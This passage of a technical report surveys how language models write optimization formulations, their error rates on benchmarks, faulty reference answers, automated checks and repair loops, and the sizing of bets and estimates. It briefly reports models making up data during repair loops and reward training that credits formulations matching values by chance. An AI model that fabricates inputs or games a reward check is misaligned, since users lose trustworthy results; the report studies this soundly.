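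To see which errors occur in practice, Li and colleagues had 13 models formulate the same 484 problems, and experts checked all 6,292 results. They found errors in the variables of 1,126 formulations, the code of 675, the constraints of 571 and the objective of only 92. More than half of the code errors came from one small model, Qwen3-4B.

### From textbook problems to interacting rules

Accuracy falls steeply as the problems become more realistic. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, cite a model that was right on about 85% of textbook problems and 38% of industrial ones. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, tested five models on three sets of problems. The two strongest got these shares right when they wrote the program directly:

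| Problem set | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MAMO-ComplexLP (undergraduate level) | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| IndustryOR (industrial cases) | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| RetailOpt-190 (many interacting rules) | 22.6% | 0.5% |

RetailOpt-190 contains 190 problems about ordering stock for shops. A typical one has three to five products, four to eight periods, and 10 to 30 constraints. Each constraint is simple by itself, but they affect one another. For instance, a product's shelf life limits how early the retailer can order it, while the delivery time limits how late. Some faulty programs count shelf life in the wrong direction, so fresh stock expires at once. Others don't set the opening stock to zero, so the plan can include sales of goods the retailer never bought.

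DeepSeek-V3.2's programs ran and returned a feasible plan for 91.1% of these 190 problems, but only one had the right optimal value. Claude Opus 4.6's programs ran less often, for 72.1% of the problems, but got 43 right. A builder who counted only the programs that ran would choose the much worse model.

The 0.5% score reflects a strict test, because the value had to be within 0.01% of the reference. With a margin of 1%, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 3.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.8%. Some answers may also have failed over a convention. For example, the reference includes no holding cost for stock in its last period of shelf life, so a program that included one would fail even if the description didn't specify the rule. The problems also consist of 38 basic cases with five numerical versions of each, so one misunderstanding can cause several failures. These factors don't come close to explaining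 a gap of 90 percentage points.

There are fewer results for newer models. Li and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the OptArgus tests because they expected these models to make too few errors on the 484 problems to be worth studying. They add that such models can still fail on harder sets, such as MIPLIB-NL. According to *OptSkills* (2026), MIPLIB-NL has 223 problems based on real optimization tasks, which can involve between a thousand and a million variables and constraints.

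Easier problems also become harder when the text doesn't give the numbers. *NLData2Opt* (October 2026) adapts textbook and school-level problems so that the model has to derive the parameters from data. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, and the best scores reached only 0.77 out of 1. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which probably do better.

### What error messages can repair

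A common remedy is to run the program, send any error message back to the model and let it try again. A message appears if the code crashes, if no plan satisfies all the constraints, or if the objective can improve without limit. A misspelled variable name produces a message, as does the reversed objective in the truck problem. The missing limit on large trucks goes undetected because the solver reports "optimal", as it would for the correct program.

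Lian and colleagues measured the effect on RetailOpt-190. They first had the models follow a template that separates the stages of formulation, and then added error messages. When no plan was possible, the message listed a minimal set of conflicting constraints.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6: ran | Claude Opus 4.6: correct | DeepSeek-V3.2: ran | DeepSeek-V3.2: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program written directly | 72.1% | 22.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% |
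| With the template | 93.7% | 31.1% | 53.2% | 3.7% |
| With the template and error messages | 99.5% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% |

For DeepSeek-V3.2, error messages raised the share of programs that ran by 44 percentage points but raised the share that were correct by only two. For Claude Opus 4.6, they eliminated nearly all the remaining crashes but added no correct answers.

Sometimes "no feasible plan" is the right answer. If the haulage firm had six large trucks and only five small ones, it could carry just 160 tonnes. A system that treats every infeasible result as a coding error will keep prompting the model to change something until a plan appears. Lian and colleagues saw models make up data during repairs and added a safeguard to prevent it.

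*OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of repair. The system patches the code if the fault is there, but if the formulation is wrong, it rewrites the formulation and generates new code from it. On 40 test cases in which separate parties had to agree on a plan, this approach, together with a check against a trusted program, raised the share of correct objective values from 66% to 93%.

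Running the program can also help if the model checks the resulting plan as well as the error messages. A plan that uses 10 large trucks, for example, may reveal that the program left out the limit of six. In Luo and colleagues' OptiCycle system, the model runs its code, reads the output and revises its work as often as its budget allows. Across nine problem sets, this raised the average score of Qwen3.5-9B from 46.5% to 65.2%.

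Some of OptiCycle's gains probably still come from fixing code. When the models wrote programs directly, Qwen3-14B scored 17.5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 58.0%. With revision, both scored between 65% and 67%. The larger model is unlikely to have understood the problems that much worse than the smaller one, so most of its early failures were probably in the code or the format of its answers.

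### Right values from wrong formulations

Most tests check a formulation by comparing its optimal value with a reference value, so a faulty formulation can pass. If the truck program leaves out the whole-number requirement, it still returns the correct plan of six large trucks and ten small ones for $9,400, because the remaining 80 tonnes exactly fill ten small trucks. For 205 tonnes, the same program returns six large trucks and 10.625 small ones for $9,650. The best plan with whole trucks is six large and 11 small, for $9,800.

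A missing constraint can stay hidden in the same way. On a 120-tonne job, the best plan is six large trucks whether or not the program includes the limit. Peran and colleagues cite tests in which a model matched the best value while including only half of the constraints.

The experts in the OptArgus tests found that such coincidences are common. Across all 13 models, 580 of the 4,788 formulations with the right optimal value were still wrong, or about one in eight. The share ranged from 1.0% to 31.1% depending on the model.

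The choice of measure also changes which model looks best. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained for optimization problems, got the right value most often, on 90.3% of the problems, but only 71.9% of its formulations were fully correct, which put it seventh. Kimi-K2.5, a general model, got the right value on 88.6% and produced a fully correct formulation on 85.1%.

### When the reference answers are wrong

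The reference answers are often wrong too. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors in seven public problem sets, and at least three experts confirmed each error. They found errors in at least 8.1% of the problems in MAMO's easy set, 16.0% in ReSocratic, 23.7% in MAMO-ComplexLP, 26.4% in NL4Opt and 54.0% in IndustryOR. Peran and colleagues give the range as 15% to 54%, which leaves out the easy set.

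*OptiMind* (2025) reports a separate, month-long review in which optimization experts found errors in 50% of IndustryOR, close to the other estimate, and in 41% of another set, OptMATH. Some problems lacked necessary data or had no feasible plan. Others were ambiguous, didn't make clear whether the variables had to be whole numbers, or had the wrong answer.

These errors in the reference answers can lower a score by failing correct formulations, or raise it by passing formulations that make the same mistakes. Peran and colleagues call the published scores "optimistic upper bounds", which is true only if the errors raise scores more than they lower them. A model that matched none of the faulty references could score at most 46% on the original IndustryOR. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.0%, so either it was tested on a corrected version or it matched many of the faulty references.

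Faulty reference answers could also make industrial problems look harder than they are. A model that correctly solved 80% of the problems in every set but never matched a faulty reference answer would score about 74% on MAMO's easy set and 37% on IndustryOR.

To remove this effect, Xiao and colleagues deleted the faulty problems and tested the methods again. ORLM, a model trained for this task, scored 90.4% on the easy set and 42.9% on IndustryOR. GPT-4o scored 70.3% and 38.1%. The drop is therefore real, but its size is uncertain because at most 46 of the 100 industrial problems remained.

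Research groups also clean the test sets differently. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) describes corrections to NL4Opt and IndustryOR, but its scoring ignores errors in variable type. A program that allows hiring part of a truck could therefore count as correct. An IndustryOR score means little without the version of the test set and the scoring method.

### Templates, search and training

A template makes the model settle the formulation before it writes code. The template Lian and colleagues used has four stages: understand the problem, write the mathematics, write the code, and compare the code with the original description. It also has the model consider whether each quantity can be a fraction, with questions such as "can you order 2.7 pallets?" On RetailOpt-190, the template raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by another 8.5 percentage points.

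The same template can lower the score of a model that has learned another format. OptMATH-Qwen2.5-32B's developers had trained it to go straight from problem to code, and its score on MAMO-ComplexLP fell from 56.2% to 30.0%. The effect also varied between models when Luo and colleagues added their five-part template to OptiCycle and let the model edit it as it worked. The score rose from 36.8% to 56.4% for Qwen3.5-4B but fell slightly for Qwen3-8B. It rose by 2.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, which used 84% more tokens. A builder should therefore test a template with the exact model that will use it.

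*SAC-Opt* describes a method that reconstructs the meaning of each part from the finished code, compares it with the original description and corrects only the parts that differ. In the truck problem, the reconstruction would contain no limit on large trucks, and the comparison could reveal the omission. The average gain over seven problem sets was 7.7%.

Another approach is to search over several formulations instead of relying on the first. A system called Autoformulation builds a tree of choices, starting with the parameters and variables, then the objective, then the constraints. One branch might allow fractions of a truck and another only whole trucks. An evaluator scores the finished formulations, and the search spends more time on the promising branches.

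Search depends on an evaluator that can recognise a correct formulation. The solver's objective value isn't enough, since the truck program without the limit looks $400 cheaper than the correct one. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Autoformulation raised the average score of Qwen3.5-9B from 46.5% to 52.6%, while OptiCycle reached 65.2% with about a third as many tokens. But Luo and colleagues designed OptiCycle and had to adapt Autoformulation for the comparison, so a set-up more favourable to Autoformulation might narrow the gap.

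Training the model itself requires many problems with correct formulations, and experts are too expensive to write them all. Developers can have a language model vary existing problems and formulate the new ones, but it makes more mistakes as the problems get harder. They can also start from a formulation that a solver has already solved and have a language model write the problem description. This guarantees that the problem has a solution, though the description can still leave out part of the formulation.

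A model can also learn from solver feedback, as the SIRL models did. It writes a program, the solver runs it, and the model receives a reward based on the result. This training may partly explain why SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B matched so many values with faulty formulations, because a formulation that gives the correct value by chance earns the same reward as a correct one.

Training doesn't reliably carry over to harder problems either. A larger SIRL model and OptMATH-Qwen2.5-32B both scored 0% on RetailOpt-190. Luo and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B, with no special training, did better on average than four specially trained models once it could run and revise its programs.

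In the previous section's invented example, sending cases to a solver without a check raised the expected loss when more than about 4% of formulations were wrong. Even Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate of the 13 models in the OptArgus tests, got 14.9% wrong on fairly easy problems. Not all of those errors would change a decision, but the rate is high enough that a system with similar stakes needs to check each formulation before anyone acts on the answer.

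## Checking the formulation before acting on the answer

A new problem has no reference answer to compare the formulation with, so a check has to find other evidence of a mistake. Another model's opinion is the weakest evidence. Failing a test that every correct formulation passes is stronger evidence, and so is a proof that the code and the written mathematics describe different problems. But none of these checks can prove that a formulation is what the user meant.

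### Review by another model

The simplest check is to have a language model compare the formulation with the description. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this in two ways. One agent (a language model with a fixed role) summarises the formulation in words, and another compares that summary with one made directly from the description. After the solver has run, a third agent explains the plan, and a fourth looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than enters it. Another agent then revises the formulation using the comments from both checks.

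With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the system solved an average of 64.3% of problems across five problem sets, compared with 32.7% when the same model answered directly. Some of that gain comes from another step, where the model identifies the standard type of problem before it writes anything. The reviews also contribute. On IndustryOR, the full system scored 45%, compared with 29% without the comparison of summaries and 41% without the check of the plan.

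It is harder to tell how often the reviewers are right. Liu and colleagues tested them on 300 formulations, 270 of which had been deliberately broken, and measured precision of 83% to 93%. A reviewer that rejected every formulation would have scored 90%.

Li and colleagues measured false alarms more directly. Their OptArgus system sends each formulation to specialist reviewers for the objective, variables, constraints and code, then merges their findings. It raised false alarms on 71 of 484 correct formulations (14.7%), compared with 51.7% for a single reviewer with the same underlying model and list of error types. The specialists also did better on the 6,292 formulations that real models had written, with an F1 score of 0.617 against 0.521 for the single reviewer. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faulty formulations found.

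A reviewer can also share the author's misreading. If GPT-4o-mini overlooks the limit of six large trucks both when it summarises the description and when it writes the formulation, the summary of the description will agree with the summary of the formulation. Lian and colleagues argue that this makes review by a language model unreliable, though they didn't measure how often it happens. Using a different company's model as the reviewer should help, but not always. In ConstraintBench, models from three companies made the same mistake about how long a task lasts.

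Stronger models make better reviewers. Li and Hai gave several models 60 correct formulations and 132 that each had one inserted change. The small model Qwen2.5-7B caught 87.1% of the changes but also rejected 53.3% of the correct formulations. DeepSeek-V4-flash, using a majority vote of five reviews, caught 93.2% and rejected 11.7%. In most of its wrong rejections, it objected that a variable could take fractional values, although the reference formulation allowed them. Some of those objections may have been fair, since reference formulations can be wrong.

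### Changing a number and solving again

A solver can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. If a formulation includes a limit on large trucks, cutting that limit to almost nothing should usually change the cost. If the cost stays the same, the limit may be missing from the formulation.

ReLoop, Lian and colleagues' system, automates this test. A language model lists the constraints and costs in the description and the numbers that control them. ReLoop then changes one number drastically, for example multiplying a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, and solves the problem again. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, ReLoop treats that part of the formulation as missing and starts a repair. It logs a change of 5% to 30% as uncertain but doesn't start a repair. A change above 30%, or a result with no feasible plan, counts as evidence that the part is present.

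In the truck problem, multiplying the limit of six large trucks by 0.001 lowers it to 0.006, so no large truck can be used and small trucks have to carry all 200 tonnes. The table shows the results for three small-truck prices.

| Small truck's price | Program | Cost before | Cost with no large trucks | Change | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Correct | $9,400 | $10,000 | 6.4% | No |
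| $400 | Limit missing | $9,000 | $9,000 | 0% | Yes |
| $370 | Correct | $9,100 | $9,250 | 1.6% | Yes |
| $360 | Correct | $9,000 | $9,000 | 0% | Yes |

At $400 the test works, although the correct program passes only narrowly. At $370 it flags the correct program, because small trucks are now almost as cheap per tonne as large ones. Lowering the threshold to 1% would fix this. At $360, both kinds of truck cost $45 a tonne, and the correct program responds exactly as the faulty one does, so no threshold can separate them. The missing limit still matters, because the faulty program may return a plan with ten large trucks.

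To prevent harmful repairs, ReLoop also undoes any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%, and then stops. This rule would reject the right repair to the faulty $400 program, because adding the missing limit raises the cost from $9,000 to $9,400, a change of 4.4%. It would also accept some wrong repairs. Suppose that, after the false alarm at $370, the model "repairs" the correct program by lowering the limit from six large trucks to five. The best plan then costs $9,150, a change of only 0.5%, so ReLoop would keep the wrong limit.

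Despite these weaknesses, the test helped on some problems. On MAMO-ComplexLP it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 answers and spoiling two. On RetailOpt-190, where the rules interact, it added no fully correct answers. Lian and colleagues explain that most of the remaining errors there involve misunderstanding the problem as a whole, and such a formulation can still respond plausibly to new numbers. The test also covers only listed constraints, so ReLoop never checks the truck limit if the model that overlooked it leaves it off the list too.

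### Tests that a correct formulation cannot fail

In July 2026, Li and Hai published a "falsification battery", a set of tests based on rules that follow from the mathematics of optimization. Each test is "sound", meaning that every faithful formulation passes it. A formulation is faithful if it uses each number in the role the description gives it, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost. A formulation that fails any of the tests is therefore not faithful.

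The main tests are easiest to see with the trucks:

- **Direction:** having more trucks available can't raise the lowest cost, and having more to carry can't reduce it.
- **Curvature:** if the firm could hire fractions of a truck, carrying 150 tonnes couldn't cost more than the average of carrying 100 and carrying 200. (It would cost $6,900, and the average is $6,950.)
- **Prohibitive price:** if large trucks become absurdly expensive, the best plan must cost the same as a plan without them, which is $10,000. A program that left their price out of the objective would stay at $4,000.
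- **Zero requirement:** carrying nothing must cost nothing.
- **Exchange:** if two kinds of truck are subject to the same rules, swapping all their numbers can't change the lowest cost.
- **Crush:** cutting a capacity to zero must leave no feasible plan, but only where a trusted reference formulation shows that this should happen.

A sound test has to accept any result that a correct formulation could produce, so some faulty formulations can also pass. The direction test requires only that the cost doesn't fall when the large trucks are removed. The cost rises from $9,400 to $10,000 in the correct program and stays at $9,000 in the faulty one, so both pass.

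The crush test doesn't help here either, because 25 small trucks can still do the job. It would catch the fault if the firm could hire only 15 small trucks. The firm couldn't then carry 200 tonnes without large trucks, but the faulty program would still find a plan with the number of available large trucks set to zero.

Li and Hai started from 326 reference formulations of NL4Opt problems and inserted one error at a time. They ran the battery with and without access to the reference, and compared it with their own version of ReLoop's threshold test. Their "core" errors are the five types in this table.

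| Inserted error | Battery with a reference | Battery without one | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reversed | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Constraint reversed ("at most" becomes "at least") | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Cost or revenue left out | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits or requirements swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| No error | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

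The battery caught 56.1% of the core errors when it had a reference and about 29% (calculated from the table) when it did not. Without a reference, it caught no omitted constraints, because nothing in the formulation shows that a constraint should be there. The threshold test caught far more omissions, but it also flagged more than half of the correct formulations, so its high scores partly reflect a tendency to flag formulations whether or not they contain errors.

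Comparing optimal values, even against a perfect answer key, would have missed the 1,321 inserted errors that left the optimal value unchanged. The battery, using the reference, caught 40.4% of them.

Some errors pass all of the tests. A program that doubles every cost still chooses the right plan, so Li and Hai call the error harmless, but it would matter to a haulage firm that bases its quotes on the total. An unnecessary constraint also goes undetected if it doesn't affect the plan at any of the values tested.

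Only the exchange test catches an error in the units of a single number, apart from a few cases where the reference reveals it. Suppose both kinds of truck are unlimited and the program divides the first kind's price by 1,000. It returns a cost of $9 for ten trucks of the first kind. After the swap, it returns $10 for 25 trucks, and the change in the answer reveals the mistake. But if only one kind has a limit, as in the original problem, the two kinds aren't interchangeable and the test can't be used.

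The guarantee of no false alarms also depends on labelling each number correctly. In the NL4Opt tests, the labels came from existing annotations. In ordinary use, a language model has to supply them, and it might mislabel a truck's load as a requirement. When Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B supply the labels and write the formulations, the battery flagged 155 of the 562 formulations that gave the right optimal value. They examined all 155 and found real defects in 23.2%; the rest were false alarms caused by bad labels.

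They then limited the tests to numbers the formulation used where their labels implied. This cut the 155 alarms to 13, but the share of wrong formulations the battery caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

For small problems, the tests take about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per formulation. But each run solves a problem about as large as the original, so if the solver needs an hour to plan tomorrow's routes, 25 runs would take about a day of computing.

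### Comparing the code with the written mathematics

Many systems have the model write out the mathematics before the code, which provides two versions of the problem to compare. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) compares them by translating both into logical formulas and giving these to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any values can meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

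The SMT solver first searches for a plan that is feasible only in the code, then for one that is feasible only in the mathematics. If the code lacks the limit on large trucks, a plan with seven large trucks and eight small ones proves the difference. They carry 204 tonnes, which satisfies the code, but the mathematics allows only six large trucks. The proof doesn't depend on prices, so it also works at $360, where the threshold test fails.

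If neither search finds a plan, the two versions have the same feasible plans. The SMT solver then looks for a pair of plans that the two objectives rank differently. If no such pair exists and at least one plan is feasible, the two versions match.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to 3,034 problems, each formulated by six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, giving 18,204 outputs. The mathematics and the code matched in 7,867 outputs and provably differed in 1,905. Most of the rest lacked usable mathematics or code.

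ReLoop's execution check passed 1,716 (90%) of the 1,905 outputs that differed. Its test of changed numbers produced a result for only 375 of the 1,905 and flagged 324 of those 375.

One output that ReLoop passed was for an IndustryOR problem about making boats, planes, trains and trucks from limited wood and steel. The mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan was to make 89 trains and nothing else, so both versions gave the correct value of 623. With different profits, the code could have returned a plan that broke the rule.

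When the mathematics and the code differ, Zhang and colleagues' system can generate new code directly from the mathematics, without a language model. If the mathematics is missing, the system can generate it from the code. After these repairs and some further revision by a language model, the share of outputs in which the two matched rose from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share with a correct answer rose much less, from 27.1% to 40.2%, so more than half of the matching outputs were still wrong.

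The method checks the code against the model's own mathematics, so it can miss errors that appear in both. In one problem about tour packages, both the mathematics and the code left out two minimum quality requirements, so the cheapest plan was to buy no packages, at a cost of zero. The comparison found only a capacity limit that appeared in the code but not in the mathematics. Fixing that discrepancy made the two versions match, but the answer remained zero instead of the correct cost of 16,300.

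Another reason is that the repair process keeps any original answer with a finite value, even a wrong one. This protects correct answers but leaves many mistakes in place. The effect is clearest with OptiMind, a formulation system that was already fairly accurate. Adding ORSMT raised its share of matching outputs from 74.3% to 96.8% but its share of correct answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The method can also check the formulation against requirements from the description, if they have been translated into formulas. That translation can contain the same omission, so it needs its own check. Problem size also limits the method. With ten seconds per problem, the SMT solver reached a verdict on nearly every problem with fewer than 100 constraints, but on only 4 of the 14 with at least 1,000.

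The comparison is much more valuable when an expert has approved the mathematics, as with the haulage firm's single abstract formulation. The SMT solver can then show that each day's code matches the approved formulation. The falsification battery could also use its crush test and catch some missing constraints.

### How false alarms damage correct formulations

A system that responds to an alarm by rewriting the formulation may replace a correct one with a faulty one. Zhang and colleagues ran the full Opt-Verifier system on their 18,204 outputs. It raised the number of correct answers from 4,931 to 7,070, but lost 511 answers that had been correct. Its comparison of summaries had flagged 58.2% of the outputs in which the mathematics and code matched, though some of those flags were probably justified, because matching versions can share a mistake. ReLoop, which makes changes less readily,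 gained fewer correct answers but lost none.

False alarms can also reduce accuracy when choosing between several formulations. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B write eight formulations for each problem and took the most common optimal value as the answer, which was right for 43.6% of the problems in MAMO's easy set. When they first discarded every formulation that failed the threshold test, the score dropped to 29.8%.

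Suppose a system writes 100 formulations and 15 are faulty, which is about the error rate of the best model in the OptArgus tests. At the rates Li and Hai measured, the threshold test would flag about 11 of the faulty formulations and 47 of the correct ones. If automatic repair fixes half of the faulty formulations it receives, it removes five or six errors. It would introduce as many new errors if it damaged 12% of the 47 correct ones.

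The result is very different when a person reviews the same alarms. At the earlier prices of $50 for a review and $2,000 for an error, the 58 reviews cost $2,900 and prevent $22,000 in losses, assuming the reviewer is always right. The falsification battery without a reference would find only about four of the faulty formulations, saving roughly $8,000 for $200 of reviews. In Li and Hai's own data, the threshold test's extra alarms are likewise worthwhile once a missed error costs at least 1.75 times as much as a review.

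Reviewing all 100 formulations would cost $5,000 and prevent losses of $30,000, which is better still. When errors are this expensive, a person should check every new formulation, and automatic checks are mainly useful for showing that person where to look. Automatic checks can replace some reviews when errors cost less or reviewers are scarce.

### When to repair and when to ask a person

It makes sense to begin with checks that are cheap and rarely wrong, and to leave matters of opinion until later:

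1. Run the program, and have ordinary code compare its numbers with the original data. This catches crashes and wrong entries before anyone spends time on the logic.
2. Compare the code with the written mathematics. If they differ and a person has approved the mathematics, generate the code again from it. If nobody has approved it, first find out which version agrees with the description.
3. Run the sound tests. If one fails, check the label of the number involved before changing the formulation.
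4. Have a different model review the formulation line by line, quoting the sentence in the description behind each constraint and listing any sentence that has none.
5. Use the threshold test to suggest places for the reviewer to look. It shouldn't start a repair by itself.

The line-by-line review finds more errors than a general one but also raises many more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tried both with a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,452 formulations, of which 576 gave wrong answers. The general review flagged only 11 of the 576, while the line-by-line review flagged 410, along with 373 of the 876 formulations that gave correct answers. After revising the flagged formulations and checking them again, the system adopted 231 revisions, and the number of correct answers among these rose from 134 to 174. The second check was essential because most of the proposed changes weren't worth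 adopting.

An automatic repair is reasonable when there is specific evidence of the fault, such as a plan that the code wrongly allows or a sentence with no matching constraint. The system should keep the original formulation, change only the part at fault and then rerun every check, because a repair can break something that worked. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, 256 outputs began with no differences between the mathematics and the code. Revision introduced differences in 116 to 161 of them, depending on the method. Some of these changes may have corrected a mistake that the mathematics and code shared, but the results are a good reason not to revise a formulation that has passed its checks.

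Repairs can also help with later problems. Xu and colleagues' OptiLoop system keeps a library of standard constraints, such as warehouse capacities and stock balances. It adds new ones after each successful formulation, along with notes on errors it has fixed. A faulty entry could spread to later formulations, so a person should approve each addition.

ReLoop allows up to three rounds of repair, but one or two are probably enough when the evidence is specific. The system should stop and ask a person if the same fault returns, if a repair fixes one test and breaks another, or if an important check is inconclusive. It should also stop and ask if the description can be read in two ways that lead to different plans, because testing can't show which one the user meant.

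The system should ask the dispatcher about the decision, because few dispatchers can read solver code. For the haulage firm, it could show the $9,000 plan with ten large trucks beside the $9,400 plan with six, and ask whether more than six large trucks are available. A dispatcher can answer that in seconds, and the answer shows which formulation is right.

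## Supplying the probabilities and payoffs

A formulation with correct constraints can still lead to a bad decision, because the solver finds the best choice only for the numbers it receives. The haulage firm could read its truck prices off a quote, but the chance that a supplier will deliver late or that a patient needs emergency care has to be estimated. In many hybrid systems, the general model makes these estimates itself.

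### A ten-point error in the Kelly formula

The Kelly formula, from 1956, gives the share of one's money to stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. It maximises the average growth in the logarithm of wealth, which also gives the fastest long-run growth. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, write it as

stake = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) ÷ *r*,

where *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit on each dollar staked. An even-money bet has *r* = 1, so the stake is 2*p* − 1. If the true chance is 55%, the right stake is 10%, and log wealth grows by an average of

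0.55 × ln(1.10) + 0.45 × ln(0.90) ≈ 0.0050 per bet.

If a model estimates the chance at 65%, the formula gives a stake of 30%. The true chance is still 55%, so log wealth changes on average by 0.55 × ln(1.30) + 0.45 × ln(0.70) ≈ −0.0162 per bet.

| Estimated chance | Stake | Log growth per bet | $1,000 after 55 wins and 45 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (correct) | 10% | +0.0050 | $1,650 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.0001 | $986 |
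| 65% | 30% | −0.0162 | $198 |
| 65%, staking half the formula's amount | 15% | +0.0037 | $1,453 |

An overestimate of five points removes all the growth, and one of ten points loses four fifths of the money, even though the formula and the arithmetic are correct in every row. Staking half the formula's amount reduces growth by about a quarter when the estimate is right, but keeps it positive when the estimate is ten points too high.

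Grady and colleagues tested five models on a simulated season of football betting, with five runs each. The models could write and run code, and they had decades of match data. All five lost money on average, with losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and 6 of the 25 runs ended with no money left. The models lost mainly because their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers' odds, which also included a margin of about 5%. Poor bet sizing added to the losses. In seven runs the model wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it to size its bets. One of these runs ended with the model accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on one match.

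A forecaster can lose money with the Kelly formula even when their forecast is better than the market's. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three outcomes. The market's probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, the forecaster's are 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true ones are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster is closer to the truth by the usual squared-error measure, but Kelly staking loses an average of 28 cents per dollar, mostly because the forecaster puts so little on the third outcome. Gu and colleagues propose trading in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, which would make money on average in this example. Their rule doesn't set how much money to risk, so it replaces only part of the Kelly formula.

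### The optimizer's curse

Estimates can also mislead when none of them is biased. Suppose a firm compares two depot sites, each of which would really save $100,000 a year. The model's estimate for each site is equally likely to be $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low. At least one of the two estimates is too high in three cases out of four, and the firm chooses the site with the higher estimate. The chosen estimate therefore averages

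0.75 × $120,000 + 0.25 × $80,000 = $110,000,

and the firm will on average save $10,000 less than it expects.

The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value has been overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces results from the 2006 paper that introduced the term. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen option is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations when there are three options and 1.54 when there are ten. Errors that all the options share do less harm. For example, if the model overestimates demand for every site by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

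When the options differ in value, the firm may also choose the wrong one. The paper's authors, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time and overstates the value of the chosen one by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. (The original paper had 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

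Bidders at auctions face a similar problem. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, where the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. The gap shows how widely estimates of the same thing can vary, though it doesn't prove that the winners overpaid, since some may have known more than their rivals.

A more accurate model reduces the winner's curse but doesn't remove it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that large false benefits can appear even when the model is accurate and well calibrated and the evaluator tests on separate data.

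The standard correction pulls each estimate towards the average of past results, and pulls harder on unreliable estimates:

adjusted value = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × past average, with *w* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true values of similar options, and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Suppose past depots saved an average of $100,000, with *s* = $20,000. Site A has an estimate of $150,000 with *e* = $40,000, so *w* is 0.2 and the adjusted value is $110,000. Site B has an estimate of $130,000 with *e* = $10,000, so *w* is 0.8 and the adjusted value is $124,000. B is the better choice, but an optimizer given the raw estimates would choose A. Ben-Haim objects that this adjustment needs a source for the past average and the error sizes. A firm can measure both if it has kept its old estimates alongside the results, but it has to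 guess when it opens its first depot.

### How good models' probabilities are

Models are often better at ranking risks than at putting numbers on them. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked leading models for the probability that each of several hundred fictional patients needed emergency care. Given one patient who needed it and one who didn't, the models rated the first higher 95% to 99% of the time. But most of the models were poorly calibrated, meaning that among patients given a probability of, say, 30%, the share who needed emergency care wasn't close to 30%. A ranking is enough for a clinic that can see only the ten most urgent patients, but an expected-value calculation needs accurate probabilities, because doubling every probability also doubles every expected loss.

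A stated probability is a reasonable guide to how a strong model will act. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about probabilities and decisions in each case. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and social-science experiments. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and when the same payoffs were presented as a bet, they often needed a higher probability before acting.

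One request for a probability gives only one sample. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. Asking several times, with new reasoning each time, therefore gives a better estimate and a first idea of its uncertainty. The spread of the answers doesn't include any error that the model makes every time.

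Mentioning the payoffs can also distort a model's probability estimate. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models the same evidence with and without payoffs. When the models answered directly, adding the payoffs moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. A builder can avoid this by asking for the probability in a separate request that doesn't mention the payoffs.

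### Explicit calculation and direct answers

The case for explicit calculation is strongest for models that answer without reasoning. When the six small models in that test answered directly, they chose the wrong action given their own stated probability between a quarter and a half of the time. Three of the larger ones made this mistake only 5% to 8% of the time when they wrote out the calculation.

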